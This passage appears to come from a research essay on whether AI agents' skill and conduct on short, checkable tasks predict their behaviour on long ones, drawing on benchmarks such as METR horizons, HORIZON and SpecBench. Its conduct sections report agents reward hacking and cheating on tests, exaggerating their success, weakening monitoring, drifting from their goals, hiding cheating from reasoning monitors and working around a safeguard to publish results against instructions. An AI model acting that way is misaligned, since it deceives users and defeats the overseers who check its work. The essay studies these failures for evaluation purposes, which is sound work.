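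Agents can also fail often at work whose results come quickly. In OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' research work, the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The success rate was lowest for writing this code, even though programmers can usually test it soon after writing it. The tasks may also differ in length and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that delay is harmless.

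Recent progress may have been uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. The three measures provide little evidence either way about slower or vaguer work.

### Testing research taste on finished experiments

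Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The value of a new research direction may take years to emerge, but testers can measure this skill quickly by using past research. A tester can describe two old ideas, hide the results and ask a model which one worked better. Because the results are already known, the tester can score the model's guess immediately.

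Wen, Si and colleagues built such a test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, another paper from 2025. Each question gave two ideas from AI research, such as two methods for getting around a model's safety training, and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They collected 1,585 pairs for testing, all published after their model's training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. They then trained the model on 6,000 other pairs.

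The trained model, which could search for related papers, chose correctly 77% of the time on the full test. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Models without this training also did no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers. On unpublished ideas, the trained model was right 63.6% of the time.

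These results weaken the claim that models can't learn from work whose results come late. The 6,000 training pairs gave the model more experience of how ideas turn out than most researchers get in a career, and it apparently learned from them. But the gap between 77% and 63.6% is a reason for caution. Published papers mostly contain ideas that worked well enough to publish, so a model may learn what gets published as well as what works.

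The test also covers only a narrow part of research taste. A benchmark score shows which of two methods did better, but not whether the benchmark was worth improving on. A researcher can choose well between methods every week and still spend three years on the wrong problem. Small experiments have a similar limit, since a technique that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Old results become less useful for testing as newer models train on more of the literature. Researchers could avoid this by asking models to predict the results of projects that are still under way and sealing the predictions until the projects end. They could collect thousands of predictions in a day, but for two-year projects the first scores would still take two years to arrive.

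## Whether skill on short tasks predicts skill on long ones

An agent's good record on half-hour tasks could support three predictions about the 40-hour data analysis. The most modest is that an agent that can merge files, fit models and draw charts as separate tasks can also do these tasks in sequence. A bolder prediction is that an agent that does two-hour analyses well will also do longer ones well. The boldest is that the agent has abilities that half-hour tasks don't require, such as planning a week's work or realising halfway through that the original question was the wrong one. According to premise 5, success on short checked tasks establishes none of these predictions. Researchers have directly tested how agents handle chained and longer tasks, but there is much less evidence about abilities that only long tasks require.

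### Hard questions and long tasks

The best-known early results concern difficulty, not length. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, taught models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In some versions the teaching consisted of only ten solved examples in the prompt. The researchers measured its value as

(E − U) / (H − U)

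where E, H and U are a model's accuracy on hard questions after it has learned from easy questions, from hard questions, or from neither. If these scores are 48%, 50% and 40%, the easy questions did 80% of the good that hard ones would have done. In four collections of questions, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It was lower when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college science and maths questions, it was 74% for models that learned from 8th-grade science questions and 57% for those that learned from 3rd-grade ones.

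In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to grade solutions to competition maths problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then had it grade attempts at the harder ones. Training on those grades could produce a better problem-solver than two standard methods that used answers from all five levels. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so skill at judging should carry over to harder problems better than skill at solving.

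These results are encouraging about training, but they don't show that an agent's scores on easy work predict its scores on hard work. The formula compares two ways of training a model, so an agent could score 100% on it and still fail most of the hard questions. The models in Hase and colleagues' study did worse on harder questions.

The hard questions were also short. A college physics question may defeat most people but take a physicist two minutes, whereas addressing 500 envelopes takes a long time but is easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of models to rank questions by how hard models find them. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. All of these questions are short, so other differences between them could easily hide the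 effect of length. Across METR's tasks, which range from seconds to 30 hours, longer tasks are clearly harder.

Kordi and colleagues were also less optimistic about training. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes left a model worse than before.

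The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods by training models on small problems and testing them on larger ones, such as moving from three-step plans to five-step ones. Every method except plain imitation improved results on the larger problems. The amount of data also matters. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that very easy examples may look too little like the final test, but harder ones force larger changes to the model and so need more data to work reliably. The best difficulty for training therefore rises with the amount of data available.

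### Chaining problems a model can already solve

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school maths problems so that each answer became a number in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes ($10) sets the price of a wallet ($100). The amount a girl still needs to buy the wallet ($5) becomes the number of pages in a letter, and the final question is how many pages the letter's writer writes in a year (1,040). A program checks only the final answer.

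The researchers tested a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, before and after different kinds of training. The table's second column shows how often the model would have solved each chain if it had been as accurate on each problem in the chain as on single problems, and if its errors had been independent.

| Problems in chain | Predicted from single problems | Before training | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
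|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 87% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 37% | 59% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 21% | 36% |
| 5 | 39% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 8 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In chains of two problems, the model got the second one right only 42% of the time, assuming it did as well on the first as it did on single problems. More practice on single problems raised its accuracy on them by four percentage points but barely changed its accuracy on chains. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require a separate skill, which involves keeping track of earlier results and using them correctly. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, because the chained questions use odd phrases like "ten times answer 1" in place of a price.

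Training on chains of problems improved the model's success, even on chains longer than any it had been trained on. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 16% of chains of four, up from 7%. But even the model trained on chains of five solved less than 4% of chains of six to eight.

Starting with the longest chains did not work because the model solved only 4% of five-problem chains. At that rate, eight attempts at one chain would all fail about three-quarters of the time, leaving no correct answer to reward. Motwani and colleagues instead started with single problems and added one problem at a time, which kept the success rate high enough for the model to learn. Developers can use this method to build long training tasks from short checkable ones, and a program can still score the result. The training also raised the model's score on a difficult maths competition from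 5.1% to 10.5%, although the model got slightly worse at geometry.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested chaining on much stronger models and more realistic work. It joined tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. The best of the four models, GPT-5.5, completed 63% of the tasks when given them one at a time, but completed every task in only 31% of the chains.

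Multiplying the success rates for individual tasks explains this gap. At 63% per task, an agent with independent errors would complete about 40% of two-task chains, 25% of three-task chains and 16% of four-task chains, or 27% overall if the three lengths were equally common. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than that, and the other models also came close to or exceeded the rates predicted in the same way. So unlike the small maths model, these agents showed no sign of doing worse on whole chains than their success on the individual tasks would predict.

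The models may still have done worse on each task than they would have done on it alone. The study has no matched single-task results to rule this out, and one comparison suggests that the way tasks are presented affects performance. When GPT-5.5 received all the tasks in one prompt, in the same order and with the same total limit on actions, it completed 49% of the tasks instead of 63%, and 15% of the chains instead of 31%.

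Completion rates varied unevenly with chain length. With everything in one prompt, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Siu and colleagues ran each test only once, and the chains contain different mixtures of tasks. They decline to treat length by itself as a cause of difficulty.

### Making the same task longer

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four-step tasks and then gave it longer ones. Each step was a simple operation on a table, such as sorting it or removing rows. The model completed all 20 test tasks with four steps, five of 20 with eight steps, and none of 20 with 16.

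The operations had not become harder. At every step the prompt offered two actions, one of them correct. The researchers also tested steps separately, each time starting with all the earlier work done correctly. From the fifth step of the 16-step tasks onwards, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The prompt normally showed every table produced so far. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table not needed for the next step, the same model chose correctly 98% of the time and completed 18 of the 20 tasks. The model had probably never learned to ignore old tables, because four-step tasks produce few of them. The shorter prompt also showed the model which tables mattered. Naming those tables in the full prompt helped, but less than hiding the contents of the others.

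A change in the model's input can ruin its performance even when the task length stays the same. The researchers trained the small model on 16-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden. It then completed all 50 test tasks in that format but none of the 50 when every table was visible, and two repeats of the training gave the same result. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* also reports that skill carried over much better to larger problems than to the same kind of problem written in a different form, where training helped very little or did harm.

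Both results involve distribution shift, which longer tasks can cause. This shift does not always hurt performance. A 27-billion-parameter model with no special training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 full 16-step tasks. In a separate set of simulated science tasks, training with shorter prompts improved the larger model's choices in both formats.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more realistic tasks, which they lengthened by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions that can complete it, so buying headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions even if an agent takes more.

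As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for tasks involving websites and robots, and later for those involving operating systems and databases. If the error rate were constant, the steepest fall would come at the start. A tester who saw only the results before the drop would be too optimistic about slightly longer tasks.

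HORIZON's results also seem to differ from METR's, in which the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. That fall may occur only because some tasks suit an agent better than others. HORIZON extends the same tasks, which should remove some of that effect. If so, METR's curve could describe a mixed collection of tasks well but poorly predict what happens when a particular job doubles in length. HORIZON's curves come from two 2025 models, though, and newer models can probably work for longer before they fail.

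Training on longer work also has drawbacks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained with different horizon settings. Those with the shortest setting tended to give up too early, while those with the longest tended to continue for too long. On one short task, an agent trained at half the longest setting succeeded in five of eight attempts. The agent with the longest setting succeeded in three, and its runs were almost twice as long. In another task, it often wrote a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. Eight attempts are too few to measure the difference well, but the failures suggest that an agent has to learn how long to persist, which depends on the task.

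### Abilities that short tasks never test

Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify the failures in HORIZON, and planning errors and forgotten instructions were among the most important causes. The exact proportions are uncertain because the researchers compared the model's classifications with a person's on only 40 runs. In one example, an agent had to buy a new product and set the right filter, but after a long series of pages it put a refurbished one in the basket, even though the instruction was still in its record. This kind of forgetting rarely shows up in short tasks, because the agent has little time to lose track of an instruction.

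Siu and colleagues found a different problem when their agents received tasks one at a time. In 15% of the failures they classified, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. This happened in only 1% of failures when the agent saw all the tasks at the start. A test that ends after one task can't show whether an agent will make an effort on the next.

The kind of work can also matter more than the time allowed for it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37, where solving a task meant earning at least 95% of the available marks. In 30 of the tasks, the agent had to use examples to work out how a scientific or engineering program behaved, then write a program that did the same. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of these (80%) but only 13 of the other 47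 (28%), which included repairing faulty analyses. A tester who used only the first group would have greatly overestimated its success on the second, although the time limit was the same. The groups may also differ in difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed only 26 minutes for the tasks it solved in the first group.

Shorter tests can change how models rank. With a one-hour limit, hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. It took 141 seconds per step, so its successes came late partly because it was slow. GPT-6 Astra came first under either limit.

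Differences between fields can be larger still. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in a note for METR that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were bad at interpreting the screen. At that ratio, an agent with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour in visual computer use. Kwa also pointed out that METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others.

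None of these experiments tests whether an agent can revise its goal. Suppose 20 hours into the analysis, the agent discovers that the survey changed how it asked about income between two years, so the comparison the user asked for is impossible. A good analyst would stop and suggest a different question. Half-hour tasks with fixed instructions and automatic scores give an agent no reason to do this, and many long tasks don't either.

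### How many checks a reliability claim needs

Even if long tasks required no new abilities, testers would need a lot of short checks to support a claim about them. Suppose a tester checks 300 of an agent's steps and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate q that is reasonably compatible with this record comes from solving

(1 − q)^300 = 0.05

which gives a q of about 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. But an agent that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps would fail at an 80-step analysis 55% of the time. A perfect record on 300 steps therefore can't rule out an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. If the tester had found one mistake, the limit would rise to about 1.6% per step, and the chance of failure to about 72%.

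To claim with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at the 80-step analysis with probability S or better, a tester needs

N = 80 × ln(0.05) / ln(S)

checked steps without a mistake. The last column of the table converts that into whole analyses.

| Success rate to establish | Clean steps needed | Equivalent in whole analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 346 | 4 |
| 90% | 2,275 | 28 |
| 99% | 23,846 | 298 |

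Dividing the work into steps doesn't reduce the total amount of checking. If a proper check takes 15 minutes per step, establishing 99% reliability would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. Several people can share the checking, and short tasks are easier to arrange, but the tester has to assume that the tested steps resemble those in the long task.

That assumption can fail even when the tester picks steps at random from real analyses. If one step in 80 is a decision about missing records, a sample of 300 will contain about four such decisions. An agent that gets all four right could still get 53% of such decisions wrong in general. If the tester's datasets were all tidy, the sample would contain no such decisions, and the tester would learn nothing about how the agent handles them, even if its record were perfect.

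Kwa's note for METR gives a similar number for whole tasks. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow collection could leave out the kind that the agent gets wrong. If each range covered one doubling of length, going from one minute to 34 hours would take 11 ranges and 3,300 tasks, compared with the 228 in METR's January collection. Having one person do each of 300 40-hour tasks at $50 an hour would cost $600,000.

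Scoring errors would also have to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, so that correct work on them was marked wrong, a flawless agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

### From four hours to forty

Suppose a tester has good results for an agent on many one-hour and four-hour analyses, all graded by people who know the data. The tester can reasonably estimate results for two-hour analyses of the same kind, because two hours falls between the measured lengths. The four-hour results are also a sensible first guess for slightly longer analyses. Training often helped most on nearby levels of difficulty, and practice on chains of three problems helped with chains of four.

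Doubling the length is already riskier. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the small model completed every four-step task but only a quarter of the eight-step tasks. A larger model would probably have done better, but the tester should still check some eight-hour analyses before relying on the agent for them. A 40-hour analysis is more than three doublings from four hours, and in HORIZON a success rate could look steady until shortly before it collapsed.

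Premise 5 therefore holds for competence, though length is only part of the reason. Agents also fail when the prompt looks different or the work is of another kind, and both can happen in a short task. This helps testers who know what might go wrong, because they can design a short task to check for it. A half-hour task using a survey in which poorer families had left the income question blank could show how an agent handles the decision at step 12, whereas a thousand four-hour analyses of complete datasets would not.

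## Whether good conduct on short tasks carries over to long ones

An agent's conduct includes whether it reports honestly, follows its instructions and stays within the scope its user authorised. This is separate from its skill. In the 40-hour data analysis, an agent that is excellent at statistics could drop the incomplete records at step 12 and still claim in its summary to have covered every household. The user would then have no reason to ask whether poorer families left the income question blank, as they could if the agent had disclosed that it dropped the records.

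Premise 5 applies to conduct as well as skill. Even if an agent has honestly reported every problem in a thousand half-hour tasks, the user still has to decide whether to believe its summary of a 40-hour one.

### Why skill does not settle conduct

Doing the work and reporting on it are separate behaviours, and training can reward them differently. Suppose one of the statistical models in the analysis gives unusable results. The user gives the report 6 out of 10 if it admits this. If it hides the problem, the user gives it 10 if they believe it and 0 if they find out. Hiding the problem therefore scores 10(1 − q) on average, where q is the chance that the user finds out, so it scores higher than admitting the problem whenever q is below 40%.

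After a half-hour task, a careful reviewer might discover a hidden problem 80% of the time, so hiding it would earn only 2 on average. If the reviewer has 90 seconds for each of 80 steps, they might discover it 10% of the time, and hiding it would earn 9 on average.

A developer could avoid this by training only on short tasks with thorough checks, where honesty always earns a higher score. But a model that reports problems only when a reviewer would probably notice them would score the same on those tasks as one that always reports them, so the developer couldn't tell from the scores which habit the model had learned. Only a model that always reports problems would include the ones a reviewer would probably miss in its summary of the 40-hour analysis.

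Greater skill could improve or worsen an agent's conduct. A better agent has fewer failures to admit, but it may also find more shortcuts and write more convincing reports. Users also give better agents longer tasks. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends only on the task's length relative to the agent's horizon, so if both double, the agent has as many failures to admit as before.

### What carry-over would look like

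Good conduct may carry over from short tasks to long ones if training gives a model general dispositions instead of separate habits for each kind of task. Some evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, in which a model that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research (described in Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the research institute MIRI). If learning to cheat can affect such different behaviour, learning to be honest might too.

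The same experiment also provides evidence that good conduct doesn't always carry over. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, though complex tasks aren't always long. A developer who had tested the model only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Long tasks also create situations that rarely arise in short ones. Twenty hours into the analysis, the agent may hit an obstacle that it can't get past by permitted means. The user's instructions may be 100,000 words back in the record, and the agent may have found files or tools that offer a shortcut. If the agent was trained mostly on half-hour tasks, there were few opportunities to reward or penalise its behaviour in such situations.

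Long runs offer more opportunities for misconduct than short ones, so testers can't decide between these views by comparing how often each contains it. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions on one step in 1,000, however long it has been working. It will do so in 0.1% of single-step tasks and 7.7% of 80-step tasks. If testers found misconduct in 30% of the 80-step runs, the rate per step would be more than four times as high as in the short tasks, which would count against carry-over. A fair comparison would also keep the model, tools and permissions the same, and count only the steps that offered a real chance to misbehave. Each available experiment meets only some of these conditions.

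### Cheating and the kind of task

Reward hacking is the best-documented form of misconduct, and its frequency varies greatly from task to task. Rogero reproduces results from METR's tests of models in 2025, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions left the rate at 80%. The rate was 70% when the model was told that the work would help Alzheimer's research, and 95% when it was asked to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Rogero doesn't give the number of attempts for each version, so the differences may be partly chance, but the model cheated most of the time under every version.

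Later models also cheated often on some tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had found a known solution instead of working one out. In other tests, models that behaved well on the standard version of a task sometimes cheated on a harder one. This fits the idea that agents cheat when they are stuck, and they can get stuck on short tasks too.

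*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of task length. It gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a program that reads one data format to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own versions ran from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. Agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, but the researchers held back tests that used several features together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group some rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The hidden tests added no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

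Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as an agent's pass rate on visible tests minus its pass rate on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the project. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

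Project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The larger projects also had fewer tests for their size, averaging about one visible test per thousand lines of code, compared with about ten for the small projects. Agents might have done just as badly on a small project with as few tests per line, or much better on a large one with ten times as many.

A gap is also weak evidence of misconduct. One agent clearly cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that writes 20 working features and can't make them work together may have tried honestly. The stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill.

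Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's data suggest that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Results from the ImpossibleBench benchmark also suggest that they do, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while *SpecBench* suggests the opposite. A tester therefore can't assume that the next model will behave better just because it is more capable.

Dishonest reports also occur outside tests. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. Rogero does not break these figures down by session length, so they do not show whether dishonest reports are more common in long sessions.

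### How cheating changes a time horizon

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. Among other things, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

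| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, solving it properly once, failing twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 67% if cheating counts as success. METR has few long tasks, so changes like this can move the whole curve. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

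METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have properly done some of the tasks it cheated on. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, leaving those attempts out removes some of the hardest cases and makes 71 hours too high. METR could not settle this from its runs, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

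The lowest figure is probably the most useful to someone who delegates work, because it counts a task as a success only if the agent did it as intended. But a user who can't recognise cheating would see something closer to the highest figure, at least until the results mattered. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, but few users could do the same. If METR missed any cheating, even the 11.3-hour figure would be too high.

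METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

### Whether agents lose sight of their goal

An agent can also depart from its instructions gradually, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Technical Report*, using a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. The drift score is how far this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

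When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profits, drift scores over 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to ignore emissions completely, greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. All four models drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit, and they were worse at selling their old investments than at choosing new ones.

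To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone could not explain it. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier answers with nonsense, the agents became more likely to drift as the number of nonsense answers grew. Agents seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as the language models in the word-and-number experiment made more mistakes when their record already contained some. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

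*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. This is good evidence that good conduct carries over to longer tasks, although even the longest of these simulations is short compared with a 40-hour task.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In the longest version of the goal-switching test, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought. In real work, an agent may likewise inherit a record left by another agent or by its own earlier mistakes.

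Menon and colleagues also ran a simple test of obedience, the closest thing here to a direct test of premise 5 for conduct. They gave each model one goal in its main instructions and a conflicting goal in the user's first message, then counted how often it followed the main instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed them every time and also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B scored next highest but was among the models that drifted when they took over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very badly on the simple test but resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in some of the other settings. A good score on the simple test was therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave when given a misleading history.

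These experiments measure obedience, which isn't always good. In another version, set in a hospital emergency room, the agent was instructed to put insured patients first and then pressured to favour the most seriously ill. Most people would probably prefer the agent that drifted. Some drift also came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after the researchers spelled out that the budget included shares the agent already held.

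### Whether long runs fail in a consistent way

A model that fails the same way every time may have learned the wrong goal or a bad habit. A model that fails differently every time is merely erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

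The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and sometimes less so.

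If this holds for the 40-hour analysis, repeating the work could reveal a hidden problem. Suppose the agent drops the incomplete records in half of its runs. The record counts from three independent runs would then differ 75% of the time, which would alert a user who compared them. If the agent drops the records every time, the counts will match and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training rewards matched what people wanted. Where rewards are badly specified, they worry that consistent errors would dominate as models improve. Rewards are likely to be badly specified for long work that people can't check well, and a model that cheats in 80% of attempts is already fairly consistent.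 The coding results also cover only which tests the agent's program passed, so they wouldn't show whether the agent misreported its work.

### What appeared in long use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most direct account of a model's conduct changing as its work gets longer. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some of its staff limited, monitored access. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

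Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to share its result only within the company, but a public benchmark's rules required entrants to publish theirs. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction and then published the result, so a half-hour test would have recorded no breach.

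In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic safeguard blocked it, the model worked around the safeguard through steps that could each look acceptable alone. It openly told the user what it was doing even as it exceeded its authority, so testing whether a model reports honestly may not help predict whether it stays within its authority, or the reverse.

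Some of the trouble was closer to a lack of skill. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept the new model's behaviour acceptable for longer. The company also built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory and can pause the work. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious breach in the following weeks. That report covers only this deployment, and Rogero recounts that in the same month OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

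OpenAI's account shows that its short tests missed serious problems, which is enough to support premise 5 for this model. The account can't show how much task length contributed. The model was new and more persistent than its predecessors, longer runs gave it more opportunities, and its tools and permissions in real use differed from those in the tests. OpenAI gives no rates of misconduct for short or long work and doesn't report running the same model on short tasks under the same conditions.

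Better results on tests built from past incidents would not be conclusive either. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because developers would then probably notice worse misconduct. If future models showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Rogero describes how a model may learn to hide signs of cheating, and continue to cheat, when developers penalise it for showing those signs in its written reasoning.

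Testers can sometimes examine conduct late in a task without a full-length run. Menon and colleagues gave their models a finished record and observed what the models did next. For the 40-hour analysis, a tester could similarly give an agent the record of the first 79 steps, including the dropped households at step 12, and ask it to write the summary. This would take the agent minutes, and the tester would only have to check whether the summary mentions the dropped households.

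## Checking long work in short pieces

If the 40-hour data analysis really consists of 80 half-hour steps, a team could give each step to a different reviewer. The strongest objection to premise 1 is that all long work may divide this way, into short pieces that people can check. Length would then increase the total effort of checking without making any work uncheckable.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses the term "factored cognition" for dividing a hard task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total labour by itself, but some methods also reduce it, in theory to a single step.

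The objection holds only if reviewers can judge each piece without knowing the whole. Someone must also be able to check that each step's output meets the assumptions of the next, and errors in different pieces must not hide one another.

The 40-hour analysis could fail on all three counts. A reviewer who sees only step 12 may approve of dropping incomplete records, like the statistician who didn't know the survey. The joins between steps can fail even when each step is sound. Step 12 might correctly average the complete records, and the last step might copy those averages accurately into a summary but label them as averages for all households. Errors can also stay hidden. If a faulty merge at step 3 duplicates 2,000 households and step 12 then drops 2,000 others, the final number of records matches the original, and the user would notice nothing unless they compared the number of records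 at every step.

Sun and colleagues planted five errors in each program for their benchmark, so they had to rule out this kind of masking. They confirmed that the test for each error still failed when the other four were present, but in real work there is no assurance that errors don't mask each other.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to save labour is to check only some of the pieces. A user who reads 8 of the 80 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding a single bad step. If ten steps are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

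1 − (70/80 × 69/79 × … × 63/73) = 67%

The table gives the chances for other sample sizes, assuming the user recognises every bad step they read.

| Steps read | Finds a single bad step | Finds at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |
| 40 | 50% | Over 99.9% |

If the user recognises only half of the bad steps they read, checking a sample of eight steps gives them a 5% chance of finding a bad step when the work contains one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one when it contains ten.

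Checking a fixed number of steps works as well on a long task as on a short one only if the number of bad steps grows in proportion to the task's length. If one step in eight is bad, a checker who samples eight steps at random will find a bad one about two-thirds of the time, whether the task has 80 steps or 80,000. If a single bad step is enough to ruin the result, and the task has only one, the checker will find it 10% of the time in the 80-step task and 0.01% of the time in the 80,000-step task.

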